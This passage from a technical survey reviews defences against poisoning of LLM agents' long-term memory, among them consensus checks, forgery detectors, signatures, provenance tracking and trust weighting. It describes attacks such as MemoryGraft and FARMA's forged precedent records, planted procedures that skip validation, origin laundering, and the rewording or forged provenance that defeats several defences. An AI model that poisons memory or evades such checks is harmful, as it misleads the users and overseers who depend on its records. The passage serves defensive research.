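where λ sets how heavily risk counts. Take an invented case in which λ is 0.3 and a user asks the agent to check a supplier list. A planted record has a similarity of 0.90 and a risk of 0.6, so it scores 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72. An honest record with a similarity of 0.80 and a risk of 0.1 scores 0.77 and moves ahead of it.

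If the risk estimate for the planted record were also 0.1, the record would score 0.87 and still rank first. The method therefore depends on an accurate risk estimate, which has to come from something that can recognise a harmful procedure. Ranking the planted record second also doesn't remove it, so an agent that retrieves three records would still receive both.

*MemGuard* (2026) tests a related method, though on ordinary benchmarks for web, terminal and software tasks. A verifier judges each finished task, and the system stores the verifier's reward, confidence and labels with the record. The system later uses them to rank risky records lower and to help decide which records to merge or retire. The agent completed more tasks with this method than with ReasoningBank in all 16 comparisons, by 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on one set of web tasks. Checking each record only once, at the start,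 accounted for the smaller part of the gain.

This is good evidence that scores attached to experience records can improve an agent's work. It provides little evidence about attacks, since the benchmarks measure success on ordinary tasks.

### A-MemGuard and the majority

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* describes A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence distinct from MemGuard, as a consensus check. The agent compares the lines of reasoning that several related memories lead to and treats one that departs from the rest as an anomaly. It then stores the anomaly in a second memory as a lesson.

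Suppose the agent retrieves four records about cleaning lists. Three lead to a plan that ends with a row count, and the fourth leads to a plan without one. The fourth contains no suspicious word, but it stands out next to the others. This contrast lets A-MemGuard notice a missing step, which a detector that reads one record at a time has no way to do. But an honest exception could look just as odd, such as a record of the one contact list on which repeated addresses should stay.

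Chen and colleagues tested A-MemGuard on planted procedures. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attacker achieved their aim on the STATE-Bench, AppWorld and MemoryArena tasks, in that order.

| Defence | Direct corruption | Adapted MemoryGraft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 / 44.6 / 62.3 | 49.7 / 56.8 / 67.9 |
| PIGuard | 19.7 / 17.2 / 26.5 | 37.1 / 46.9 / 56.7 |
| OWASP Agent Memory Guard | 16.4 / 20.2 / 24.3 | 33.6 / 41.9 / 50.4 |
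| Claude Opus 5.5 as auditor, rewriting records | 20.6 / 14.8 / 21.5 | 26.4 / 27.9 / 27.3 |
| A-MemGuard | 22.1 / 24.7 / 19.8 | 15.3 / 20.4 / 10.9 |

A-MemGuard was clearly the strongest of the four defences against MemoryGraft, though it was the weakest against direct corruption on two of the three sets. Its result against MemoryGraft fits its method, because it compares records with each other and doesn't depend on suspicious wording. Agents also completed more of their legitimate tasks with it (65.0% instead of 37.2% on STATE-Bench under the MemoryGraft attack), so it wasn't just discarding memories indiscriminately.

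Chen and colleagues had no reason to overstate A-MemGuard's performance, because they were testing it as a rival to their own defence, which also uses a record's origin and scored even better. The auditor's result was middling, whereas in the OEP study a model auditing maths records nearly stopped MemoryGraft, though not OEP itself. An auditor's performance evidently depends a lot on the task and the records.

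Consensus fails once most of the records being compared are planted. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* describes FARMA, an attack designed to create such a majority. The attacker forges records stating that a safety check has already taken place, rather than instructions to skip it, then adds more records that cite the earlier ones as precedent.

FARMA succeeded in all 50 trials on a health-records agent, with or without A-MemGuard, on each of three models. A-MemGuard lowered FARMA's success rate only from 52% to 46% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on a shopping agent. A more compute-intensive version of A-MemGuard, which uses a language model as judge, also failed on the health-records agent.

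The researchers state that A-MemGuard works when an attacker adds few records, as in MemoryGraft, and fails when the attacker floods the store. They tested only flooding, though Chen and colleagues' results support the claim about small numbers of records. The defence's success depends on how many planted records reach the comparison, not how many are in the store. In the original MemoryGraft experiment, about half of the retrieved records were planted, so neither planted nor genuine records had a clear majority.

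The FARMA test may also have been unusually hard for A-MemGuard. If the attacked runs started from an empty store, as the comparison runs did, there were no genuine records to form a majority.

### SENTINEL's checks for forged reasoning

The same team built SENTINEL to stop FARMA. Each candidate record passes through up to five layers:

1. A keyword filter rejects openly unsafe wording.
2. A labelling step rates the record's declared source as trusted, external or unknown.
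3. A threshold rejects records whose source rating is too poor.
4. A second screen looks for further harmful patterns and computes a simple risk score.
5. The Reasoning Guard examines records that look like the agent's own past reasoning.

The Reasoning Guard looks for five signs of forgery. The record may claim to be internal reasoning although it came from outside. It may cite more past runs than the store contains. It may be unusually dense in the stock phrases of decision logs, claim an implausibly perfect history, or follow a standard template too closely. Each sign gets a value sᵢ between 0 and 1, and the forgery score is their weighted sum:

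F = 0.2 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅).

The system rejects a record if F is above 0.5. A record that fully shows three of the signs scores 0.6 and is rejected, but no single sign is enough for rejection. The second sign is the most interesting, because the system checks for it by comparing the record with the actual memory. If a record cites 15 earlier runs and the store holds only four, the claim is easy to disprove.

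SENTINEL cut FARMA's success rate from 100% to 0% on the health-records agent, from 52% to 6% on the question-answering agent and from 48% to 0% on the shopping agent. It flagged none of 326 honest records, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. On the health-records agent, all of the protection came from the Reasoning Guard. Removing it returned FARMA's success rate to 100%, while removing any other layer made no difference.

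These results are less impressive than they look, because the team drew up the list of suspicious phrases by studying FARMA's own templates. In a preliminary test against an attacker who knew SENTINEL's patterns and reworded the records, the Reasoning Guard gave no significant protection, though the paper gives no figure. The paper suggests having a language model check the meaning of each claim. This would be slower than the current checks, which take under a millisecond per record.

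The forged records in these tests fall somewhere between facts and procedures. They changed how the agent did a task through a claim about the past that someone could check. A planted procedure that only leaves out a step contains no such claim. The team did not test SENTINEL on MemoryGraft's records. The keyword filter might catch some of them, since they use phrases such as "skip validation", but it could also reject an honest record that warns against skipping validation.

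### Records that are harmless one at a time

Most of these checks evaluate records one at a time, so an attacker can spread the harm across several. In one type of case in *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), one memory records that a company has a second server, another records that this server is faster, and a third contains its address. An agent sends its work to the attacker only if it reads all three.

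Gao and colleagues tested ten models on 1,227 cases of three kinds. In the first, a single record is openly wrong. In the second, several plausible records do harm together. In the third, a record has no effect until a certain situation comes up, such as the monthly financial report. The table gives the percentage of later tasks on which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Single record | Combined records | Dormant record | All cases |
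|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37 | 51.73 | 76.72 | 62.55 |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.77 | 22.54 | 27.80 | 20.09 |
| Language model as judge at writing | 12.11 | 22.42 | 19.23 | 17.84 |
| Filter for unusual memories | 41.07 | 20.41 | 54.07 | 43.39 |
| Trust scoring from Sunil and colleagues | 8.36 | 29.80 | 36.99 | 27.27 |
| Mixed defence | 3.94 | 11.64 | 14.16 | 10.70 |

The consistency check compares a new record with its context and the existing memory, without seeing any later request. It removed nearly nine tenths of the harm from single records, but only about two thirds from dormant ones and a little over half from combined ones. Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot. That is fair for the cases that got through, though the check stopped most of the harm overall. Accuracy on ordinary work fell only slightly, from 94.40% without a defence to 93.71%.

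Trust scoring did much better in this test than in the study that introduced it, and it did so without emptying the memory. The two tests used different models and attacks, so the difference may be better evidence of how much the method depends on its settings than of how good it is.

A combined attack fails if any of its parts is blocked. If a filter had an independent 30% chance of catching each of three necessary records, all three would pass only about 34% of the time (0.7³). This may be why the filter for unusual memories did little against single records but cut combined attacks by more than half. The agent also has to retrieve all the parts together, and it received only three memories per request. In 39% of the combined cases tested with defences applied when memories are written, the records got into memory but the search didn't return the full set. When the search did return the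 full set, the attack usually worked.

To check that the harm really came from the combination, Gao and colleagues removed records from the prompt and measured how far the answer changed. For two records i and j, they computed

Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ,

where Δᵢ is the change from removing record i alone, and Δᵢⱼ is the change from removing both. If the attack needs both records, removing either one undoes it completely, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the records merely repeat each other, removing one changes nothing and Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The measured average was 0.176, which points towards records that need each other, though not strongly.

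The mixed defence did best on all three kinds. It combines the consistency check and the filter for unusual memories with a search that favours reliable sources, so its result isn't due only to inspecting what memories say.

More than half of the MemPoison cases concern user preferences, and the rest concern facts, instructions and the state of a task. None is a planted experience. Reviewers also dropped or repaired cases in which the combined records failed to do harm, so the rates are for attacks already selected to work. The same problem probably applies to procedures, and may be worse there, since every record in SkillPoison was a true success. Checking the finished skill instead would not easily solve this, because distillation hid some of the warning signs in the SkillJack experiments.

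## Defences that track where a memory came from

An agent can check who wrote a record and which sources it draws on, instead of judging the record by its wording. Srivastava and He suggest a simple version of this in the MemoryGraft paper, though they didn't test it. The agent would sign the record of each success it achieved itself and ignore every record without a valid signature.

### Signing successful tasks

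The scheme needs two matching keys. A private key makes signatures and stays in a secure enclave, a protected part of the computer that other programs can't read. A public key can only check signatures. The steps are:

1. The agent finishes a task, and the environment confirms that it succeeded.
2. The software joins the request q and the trace R and computes a hash H(q ‖ R), a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text.
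3. It signs the hash with the private key, σ = Sign(H(q ‖ R), K_priv), and stores q, R and σ together.
4. When a later search returns the record, the software computes the hash again and checks σ with the public key. If the check fails, the record never reaches the prompt.

Signing records with a private key held in an enclave should stop the ten records in the MemoryGraft experiment, because the attacker's code wrote them straight to the store without the key. But hiding the key may not be enough, because the agent in that experiment ran the attacker's code, and code that runs with the agent's permissions might be able to get a signature from the enclave. To prevent this, the enclave would have to sign only records that had really passed the success check.

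The filter would also drop legitimate records from other sources. AutoGPT, for example, did better with a skill library written by Voyager, another agent. To keep that benefit, an agent would need a list of other signers whose records it accepts.

### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the steps were safe or that the lesson applies to other tasks. For example, an agent that skips the row count and still passes the success check would sign the shorter procedure.

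Attackers can also get the agent to write the harmful text itself, as in MINJA and OEP, or rely on true successes, as in SkillPoison, and the agent would sign the resulting records in all of these cases.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, tested signatures alone against simplified versions of earlier attacks. Signatures stopped an attack modelled on AgentPoison, because the attacker had no registered key. They failed against one modelled on MemoryGraft. Ouyang and Hou assume that the planted record arrives through a channel the agent accepts, such as a tool's output or an uploaded document, so the agent saves it under its own signature. Srivastava and He assume a different route, which is why their result seems to contradict this one.

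### Following a memory back to its sources

Ouyang and Hou's own system, also called MemLineage, signs every memory and records which earlier items influenced it. Each memory has a trust level:

- 0 for trusted content, such as the user's own words
- 1 for content derived from trusted sources
- 2 for content derived from untrusted sources
- 3 for outside content, such as a web page

When the agent writes a new memory c, the software gives each source p in the agent's context a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much p influenced c. The new memory gets the highest level among the sources whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

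level(c) = max level(p), over all sources p with w(p, c) > τ.

Suppose the agent reads a web page (level 3) and the company's style guide (level 0), then writes a note on cleaning supplier lists. If the page's weight is 0.8, the guide's is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, both sources count and the note gets level 3. If the agent later turns the note into a skill, and the note's weight is 0.7, the skill also gets level 3, even if none of the page's wording remains.

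Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of rewrites, provided that every link in the chain has a weight above τ. The proof follows almost directly from the rule, so the protection depends on getting the weights right. They offer three methods for setting them. The simplest gives a weight of 1 to everything in the context, which misses little but marks many harmless memories as untrusted. An agent that looked up one date format online would mark the whole skill as untrusted. The second method asks another language model to score each source's influence. The third reads the model's internal attention values, which requires access to the model's parameters.

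Small losses add up over a long chain. Ouyang and Hou consider a judge whose first weight is 0.9 and whose later weights shrink by 30% at each step, to 0.31 at the fourth link and 0.22 at the fifth. With the threshold τ at 0.30, the label passes through four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. They recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of five.

The design is weakest when no source exceeds the threshold, because the software then labels the new memory as trusted. Ouyang and Hou call this default conservative, but for security it is permissive. They acknowledge that an attacker could remove the untrusted label by tricking the judge into giving low scores, and they suggest that cautious users reverse the default.

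The software assigns a low weight when it can't reach the judge, which looks like a mistake. The paper describes this as triggering safety, but under the rule above, a low weight removes the source from consideration. An outage could therefore turn a note based on a web page into a trusted memory.

### Stopping the action instead of the memory

MemLineage keeps untrusted memories and lets the agent read them, but checks them before a sensitive action such as making a bank transfer, changing a file or running code. It can refuse the action, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again, or replace a suspicious value with one from a trusted source. For example, if a web page supplied the recipient of a payment, MemLineage can substitute the recipient named on a trusted bill.

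Refusing suspicious tool calls can work against planted records that add a harmful action, but not against those that leave out a safeguard. If an agent follows a planted procedure that skips a row count, it makes no suspicious call in place of the count, so the software has nothing to refuse.

In the main test, all three attacks succeeded when there was no defence, and MemLineage stopped all three. The third attack plants only the parts of a harmful memory, which the agent then combines through its own summaries. The test used a scripted attacker and agent, with no language model, so it shows that the software follows its rules, but not how often a real agent would write memories that escape them.

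Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with a real model. Only one succeeded against the undefended agent. After they deliberately made the agent vulnerable to text from tools, all six attacks succeeded without a defence or with signatures alone, and none succeeded with MemLineage.

### Binding authority to origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that an attacker can too easily break the links between a memory and its sources. The paper describes three ways of hiding an untrusted origin, which it calls laundering:

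- The agent rewrites a web page in its own words, and the link to the page disappears.
- A trusted tool repeats text that came from the attacker.
- Several planted items make the same claim, so it appears to have independent support.

Louck's June 2026 scheme fixes a memory's authority when the agent stores it, based on the channel it came through. Content from the user or a trusted tool can justify actions, the agent's own notes can inform its work, and outside content has no authority to act. Anything based on untrusted content stays untrusted, even if it is reworded. A tool's output is also untrusted if the agent gave the tool untrusted input.

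Before the agent makes a payment, changes a setting or sends data, the software checks where the key value, such as the account number, came from. If it came from untrusted memory, either two independent trusted sources must confirm it or the user must approve that exact action. An approval works once and covers a specific tool, value and amount, so an attacker can't reuse it or swap the account number afterwards.

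Suppose the agent saved a supplier's new account number from a web page. When the user later asks it to pay the supplier, the payment goes through if the number matches the company's supplier register and the bank confirms it. If the number matches the register but the bank doesn't confirm it, the agent has to ask the user.

### What the machine-checked proof guarantees

Louck wrote a formal model of the scheme in TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave, and used a program called TLC to check all 3,270 states the model could reach. In every state, an untrusted memory could justify a consequential action only with two independent confirmations or fresh approval from the user.

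When Louck removed the origin labels from the model, TLC found a violation. It also found one when the defence relied on a memory's content or on links that rewriting can break. In that case, the agent stored untrusted text, paraphrased it and acted on it.

The model has only three memory slots and at most two sessions. To extend the result beyond this size, Louck used TLC to check that every step from a state satisfying a set of safety conditions preserves them, even if the system could never reach that state. Louck argued partly by hand that this check covers any number of memories and sessions, so there is still no complete machine-checked proof for systems of unlimited size.

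The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The software labels every item with its true origin, using a channel whose identity it has verified.
- The trusted sources that confirm a value are really independent.
- The attacker can't break the cryptography or control the channel through which the user approves actions.

Another assumption in the model is that paraphrasing changes the text inside an existing memory slot, so the origin label stays where it was. A real agent usually writes a new note, and the software has to work out which sources went into it. Louck acknowledges that the software may be unable to trace a value that an agent pieces together from several fragments in its context.

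The safe solution is to mark a new note as untrusted if anything in the agent's context was untrusted. But this rule is much like MemLineage's simplest weighting method, and it would mark just as many harmless notes as untrusted. In practice, the two designs may be more similar than Louck's comparison suggests.

The proof does not establish whether an authorised action is sensible. It also does not cover actions the agent fails to take, such as a skipped validation step, or memory shared between agents. Louck explicitly excludes untrusted memories that only influence an answer. That exclusion applies to most of the damage in the OEP study, where agents got maths and medical questions wrong.

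### Tests of origin-bound authority

Louck compared the scheme with other defences on eight models. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Defence | Direct attack | Attack with laundered origin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Trust score based on content | 0 | 68 |
| Links to sources, modelled on MemLineage | 0 | 47 |
| Origin-bound authority | 0 | 0 |

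With each defence, the agent still carried out every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. Under origin-bound authority, legitimate actions based on unconfirmed outside information always needed the user's approval.

The zeros were nearly guaranteed, because the test gave the software correct origin labels and the rule blocks any action based on an untrusted value. Louck calls the result a structural consequence of the design. The comparison with MemLineage isn't direct either. Louck's version of MemLineage assumes that summarising removes the link to the source, but MemLineage's simplest method would keep that link.

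A further experiment tested the defence on Mem0, an existing memory system that rewrites what it stores. The attack worked in 50% of 96 runs without the defence and in none of 96 with it, so the origin labels survived the rewriting.

Most of these attacks planted facts or instructions, but Louck also adapted MemoryGraft, which plants procedures. The adapted attack succeeded 41% of the time without a defence, 3% of the time when a language model judged the content, and never with either origin-bound authority or the version based on links to sources. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer origin-bound authority to links for this attack. Only consequential actions counted as successes, so the test would have missed a planted record that merely led the agent to skip a check.

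### Ranking, gating and capping

Provenance can also affect a memory long before the agent acts on it. Suppose the agent treats email as untrusted, and a supplier emails to say how it wants its contact list cleaned.

| Method | What happens to the email's advice |
|---|---|
| Ranking | It loses points in the memory search, but can make up for them by closely matching the request |
| Gating | The software either admits it or rejects it, or does the same with an action based on it |
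| Capping | It can have some influence, but only up to a fixed limit |

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) found that ranking either did nothing or removed far too much, even though it seems the gentlest defence because it removes nothing outright. The test used Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's own company develops.

The experiment used chat histories from LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. For each of 120 questions, Karunanidhi added three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary language. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the store but cut accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%.

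Aegis screens the content of each memory before saving it. The screen blocked none of the 360 false memories, although it caught up to 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test. Karunanidhi argues that a content screen can't detect a false statement without access to the truth.

That left the ranking, which added points for trusted sources. With the standard settings, accuracy was 31.7%, barely above the 30.0% without the defence (p = 0.80). If the ranking had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 80% of the time.

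### Why a heavier weight shuts out useful memories

Leaving out some smaller terms, Aegis scores a memory as

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust.

Here, wₛ and wₜ are the weights for similarity and trust. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted content. A trusted memory therefore outranks an untrusted one only if the untrusted one's lead in similarity is smaller than 0.7 × wₜ / wₛ. With the standard weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, this limit is 0.175. The false memories led by 0.32 because they repeated the wording of the questions.

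Karunanidhi then tried weights of 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust, which raised the margin to 0.544. The invented example below shows the effect of these weights.

| Memory | Similarity | Score, standard weights | Score, heavier trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, trusted | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| False answer, untrusted | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| Loosely related chat, trusted | 0.40 | 0.345 | 0.425 |
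| Useful email, untrusted | 0.90 | 0.540 | 0.405 |

The heavier weight ranks the correct answer above the false one, but it also ranks a loosely related chat above a very relevant email. A store with hundreds of trusted memories will have enough loosely related ones to fill the search results.

Karunanidhi tested this on a store with no false memories, in which the correct answers came from untrusted sources. Accuracy fell from 85.8% without the ranking to 4.2% with the heavier trust weight, because the search no longer returned the evidence for any of the 120 questions. The agent usually said that it didn't know rather than giving a false answer.

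On the original poisoned store, the heavier weight raised accuracy to 47.5%, but false memories still made up 8.8% of the search results. An attacker who copies the wording of a question can therefore get some text past a weight that completely excludes genuine evidence. The heavier weight did better when most of the untrusted content was harmless and irrelevant to the questions, raising accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0%, partly by removing the irrelevant memories.

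Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works well for this kind of score. The argument is plausible, but the experiment tried only two settings and one similarity measure, and a value in between might lose less evidence. Karunanidhi proposes reserving a limited number of places for untrusted memories, which would keep them from taking over the results or disappearing from them, but nobody has tested this yet.

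### A cap on how much a source can change a belief

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a different cap. Singh's memory stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses. Every new statement changes the probabilities according to its reliability:

reliability = min(provenance, content).

The provenance score depends on the channel, and the content score depends on how confident the wording sounds. The provenance score caps the overall score, so if web pages have a provenance score of 0.2, a confident claim on a web page still gets only 0.2. The cap is useful because confident wording is easy to fake. Singh's system gave confidently worded false statements an average content score of 0.96.

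In a simulation, four trusted statements established a fact, and an attacker then contradicted it up to 50 times through a channel with a score of 0.2. The attack never changed the stored fact in a memory that used channel scores. It always succeeded against a memory that kept the latest statement. Against a memory that followed the majority, it always succeeded with ten or more false statements.

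The cap worked at any volume for channels with scores of up to 0.5, and failed above about 0.55. This is because, when there are two possible values, the formula multiplies the odds of a stated value by r / (1 − r), where r is the statement's reliability. When r is 0.2, this factor is 1/4, so each false statement makes the agent *less* likely to believe the value it states, and ten would reduce the odds by a factor of about a million.

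That goes further than ignoring an untrusted source. If the software applies the formula literally, an attacker could make the agent doubt a true statement by repeating it through a web page. Singh doesn't test this attack, but found in a related test that accuracy fell from 100% to 54% when correct updates came through a channel with a score of 0.3.

These tests all concerned facts. The formula is for choosing between competing values, and it isn't obvious how to apply it to procedures, because two ways of cleaning a list may both be right for different lists.

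### A provenance gate on stored experience

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, come closer to planted procedures. They built a memory manager called CURATOR for agents that run on small devices and share lessons from past tasks. It scores each lesson by its expected value, minus its expected harm, divided by the space it takes up:

score = (value − λ × harm) / size,

where λ sets how much harm counts. Harm includes a provenance risk, and the agent admits a lesson from another agent only if the score exceeds a threshold.

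The researchers planted four harmful lessons per run, in the style of PoisonedRAG, MemoryGraft and MINJA. Without CURATOR, the attacks succeeded 75% of the time on targeted requests. With CURATOR they never succeeded, and accuracy over all tasks rose from 52.8% to 60.5%. The gain came from tasks that outdated or poisoned lessons had disrupted, while accuracy on the rest stayed about the same. When the researchers removed the provenance risk from the score, attack success returned to 75%. In a test on physical devices with robot arms, about 2% to 3% of attacks still succeeded.

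Provenance risk depends on a lesson's origin, but it also rises if the lesson reads like an instruction or has reinforced itself over several sessions. Honest lessons from other agents have the same outside origin as planted ones, so the other two signs must separate them. Because the researchers removed all three signs at once, the test can't show how much origin contributes. A planted success that reads like an ordinary work log might pass, as false precedents often did in MPBench. The paper combines the results for the three attack styles and gives no separate result for MemoryGraft.

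### When the origin is forged or hidden

All these defences weaken if an attacker can make a memory appear to come from a more trusted source. Three of the studies measured this.

| Defence | What the attacker did | Attack success, correct origin | Attack success, false origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on beliefs (Singh) | Passed the false claim through a trusted tool | 0% | 100% |
| CURATOR (Wu and colleagues) | Made 15 lessons look like the agent's own | 0% | 30% |
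| Origin-bound authority (Louck) | Took over one trusted source | 0% | 0% |
| Origin-bound authority (Louck) | Took over two independent trusted sources | 0% | 67% |

Singh's cap failed completely because the false claim inherited the tool's high score. Marking the tool's output as untrusted brought the rate back to zero, but Singh only simulated this tracking. CURATOR still gave some protection, presumably because it also checks a lesson's wording and history.

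Louck's scheme requires two confirmations, so it tolerates one compromised source. When two sources were compromised, requiring three confirmations brought the attack success rate back to zero, but the scheme had to ask the user more often. The sources must also be independent. When two of them belonged to the same provider, simply counting confirmations let 67% of attacks through, while checking for shared providers stopped them all.

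An accurate origin label can still be unhelpful when an agent learns from many people. Louck's threat model treats messages from other users as untrusted. An agent strictly following this rule would need extra confirmation before using a lesson from one customer's task to fill in the details of another customer's payment. If the agent instead trusted all its customers, an attacker could sign up as one, and the agent would trust the attacker's lessons even though their origin was labelled correctly.

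## Checks on forming, reusing and deleting procedures, and what defences cost

A lesson can be wrong for the next task even if its author is honest and its origin label is correct. The rule about repeated email addresses came from the agent's own work on a customer file, but applying it to a file of orders would ruin that file. Some defences therefore test whether a procedure works beyond the case it came from, regardless of who wrote it.

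### Seeking more cases, and debate

OEP depends on an agent turning a few odd cases into a general rule, so Wang and colleagues tested two checks that apply when the agent writes the rule. Active search makes the agent look up a wider range of cases before it generalises. With debate, independent agents question the proposed rule before it goes into memory. The table gives percentages for maths, medicine and tools, in that order.

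| Check | Harmful rule formed | Behaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.43 / 68.29 / 85.09 | 59.14 / 52.00 / 71.93 |
| Active search | 44.57 / 31.14 / 51.75 | 37.43 / 27.43 / 46.49 |
| Debate | 33.14 / 24.00 / 35.96 | 28.86 / 21.43 / 30.70 |

As before, the behaviour rate counts new wrong answers in maths and medicine, and an abnormal number of extra steps in tool-use tasks. Debate cut the rate by more than half in all three areas. Search cut it by a third to a half, and on maths search did little better than the model that audited memories in the earlier test (40.29%).

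Both checks seem to work only by preventing the rule from forming. On maths, the behaviour rate was 76% of the rule-formation rate when there was no check, and 87% when there was debate. A bad rule that got past the debaters was therefore no less harmful than one formed without a check.

OEP was weaker when Wang and colleagues mixed ordinary cases into the agent's history. Search supplies cases of this kind, but it would presumably help less if the attacker had also planted cases where the agent searches.

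The results don't include how many sound rules passed either check. If the debaters had rejected every new rule, they would have stopped OEP completely, but the agent would also have lost the nine points that unpoisoned memory added to its maths score.

### Reviewing skills and monitoring actions

In a small exploratory study, Ying and colleagues tested checks on skills. A language model reviewed each new skill and blocked those it classified as malicious. Separately, a monitor blocked actions at run time if they matched any pattern on a fixed list of risky patterns.

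| System | Check | Tasks that still triggered a violation |
|---|---|---|
| SkillX | Review | 1 of 15 |
| SkillX | Monitor | 0 of 15 |
| SkillX | Both | 2 of 15 |
| Anything2Skill | Monitor with 16 patterns | 17 of 20 |
| Anything2Skill | Monitor with 54 patterns | 4 of 20 |
| Anything2Skill | Review and 54 patterns | 1 of 20 |

The review result on SkillX looks too good. The reviewer blocked only 9.2% of the poisoned skills, yet just one task still triggered a violation. Without a defence, 56.2% of the full set of 32 tasks did. The same model reviewed the skills and helped to score the result. After it had removed the skills it classified as malicious, it had little left to flag during scoring, so a harmful skill it failed to recognise would have counted as a success for the defence.

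The monitor's result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the two checks interfered with each other because the review removed some skills and the agent then picked others whose actions didn't match the monitor's patterns. That is possible, but a difference of two tasks in 15 could just as well be chance.

The original patterns missed most violations on Anything2Skill because the skills described the same actions in milder words. Ying and colleagues then added patterns to cover what the monitor had missed, so the improvement doesn't show how well the monitor would handle new wording.

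The researchers didn't measure how often the SkillX monitor blocks legitimate actions. The Anything2Skill test couldn't show how the checks treat skills from honest work either, because all 30 skills came from disguised records. A longer list of patterns would probably also block more genuine backups and emails.

### Anti-Persistence and the error-reproduction cycle

Another option is to stop storing rules and skills altogether, as Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind OEP, do with Anti-Persistence in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. The design is meant to break the cycle of error reproduction, which has four steps:

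1. The agent stores a faulty rule, such as one to delete every row with a repeated email address.
2. It follows the rule on a new task.
3. The software stores the record of that task.
4. A model reads this record, perhaps with others like it, and writes a new rule with the same fault.

Deleting the original rule after step 3 doesn't prevent step 4. The team gives the chance that one round of rule-writing completes the cycle as

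q × α × η.

Here, q is the chance that the model reads records of work done with a faulty rule in the prompt, α is the chance that it then writes a faulty rule, and η is the chance that the system stores it. The chance that all three happen in a single round is qαη, which is 18% if q is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.9. Unlike the reproduction number in EVOMAL, this product doesn't predict whether the fault will spread.

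Anti-Persistence makes η zero. The agent keeps its trajectories, meaning full records of what it did and saw, along with their outcomes. For each task it retrieves up to five relevant records and uses them in one of four ways:

- It reads the records directly.
- It extracts patterns of action from past successes.
- It draws up a plan from past successes.
- It lists mistakes to avoid from past failures, with one success for contrast where possible.

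The agent chooses a method based on how well each one worked on up to ten similar past tasks. A success scores 1 if the agent read the records directly and 0.95 if it needed an extra model call to write guidance. More similar and more recent tasks count for more, and methods the agent has seldom tried get a bonus. The agent discards the guidance after the task.

Wang and colleagues tested Anti-Persistence with three models on text versions of household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. After ten rounds of learning, the agent completed an average of 59.9% of new tasks with Anti-Persistence, compared with 53.5% with stored records alone, 49.0% with stored rules alone and 49.3% with both. Anti-Persistence also needed the fewest model calls of the four methods, averaged over all settings.

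In the most direct test, the agent wrote guidance the same way each time, but the guidance was either discarded or kept. The table shows the percentage of new tasks completed, and its last column is for an agent without memory.

| Model and tasks | Discarded | Kept | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7 | 26.7 | 29.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3 | 34.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0 | 92.7 | 70.4 |
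| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0 | 47.3 | 36.0 |

With Llama-4-Scout, keeping the guidance wiped out the benefit of having a memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next lost much less. This is good evidence for discarding guidance, but it doesn't establish that repeated errors caused the losses, because guidance written for one task may suit the next one badly. Earlier and later rules were also associated, which fits the cycle but doesn't prove it.

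None of these experiments involved an attacker. A planted record labelled as a success would qualify for three of the four methods, and it would qualify for the fourth as the contrasting success, so the agent could repeatedly write bad guidance from it. OEP also worked when agents read the planted cases directly without writing a rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that retained records can carry errors into later tasks.

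The design should make cleanup easier, though, because once someone deletes the planted record, no skill that the agent made from it remains. The deletion does not remove records of jobs that the agent did under the planted record's influence.

### What deletion has to reach

An agent that keeps skills needs a way to find everything that came from a bad record. Ding and colleagues call this deletion propagation and list it among five properties that a system with persistent memory should preserve. They reviewed 435 works and found more research on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it. Ying and colleagues recommend linking every skill to its source records, so that deleting or quarantining a record triggers a review or removal of the skills made from it.

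Suppose an agent has genuine records of cleaning a customer file and a newsletter list. An attacker has planted a third record, about a supplier list, that leaves out the row count. The agent writes a contact-list skill from all three records, follows it on a partner list and stores that job as a success. It later writes a monthly-check skill from the partner-list job and a genuine job on an event list. Someone then finds and deletes the planted record.

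| Item | Connection to the planted record | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, newsletter and event records | None | Keep them |
| Contact-list skill | The agent wrote it partly from the planted record | Rewrite it from the customer and newsletter records, then test it |
| Partner-list record | The agent was following the contact-list skill | Remove it, or redo the job with a row count |
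| Monthly-check skill | The agent wrote it partly from the partner-list record | Rewrite it from the event record, then test it |

If the software stores only the sources of each skill, it will find the contact-list skill but miss the partner-list record, which has no source because the agent produced it itself. To find that record, the software must also store which skills were in the prompt during each job. The formal analysis by Wang and colleagues attaches this information to every record. In their notation, deleting a set of rules R changes the rule store from S to S \ R but leaves the record store M unchanged, so anything that spread through M remains unless someone follows the links between skills and records.

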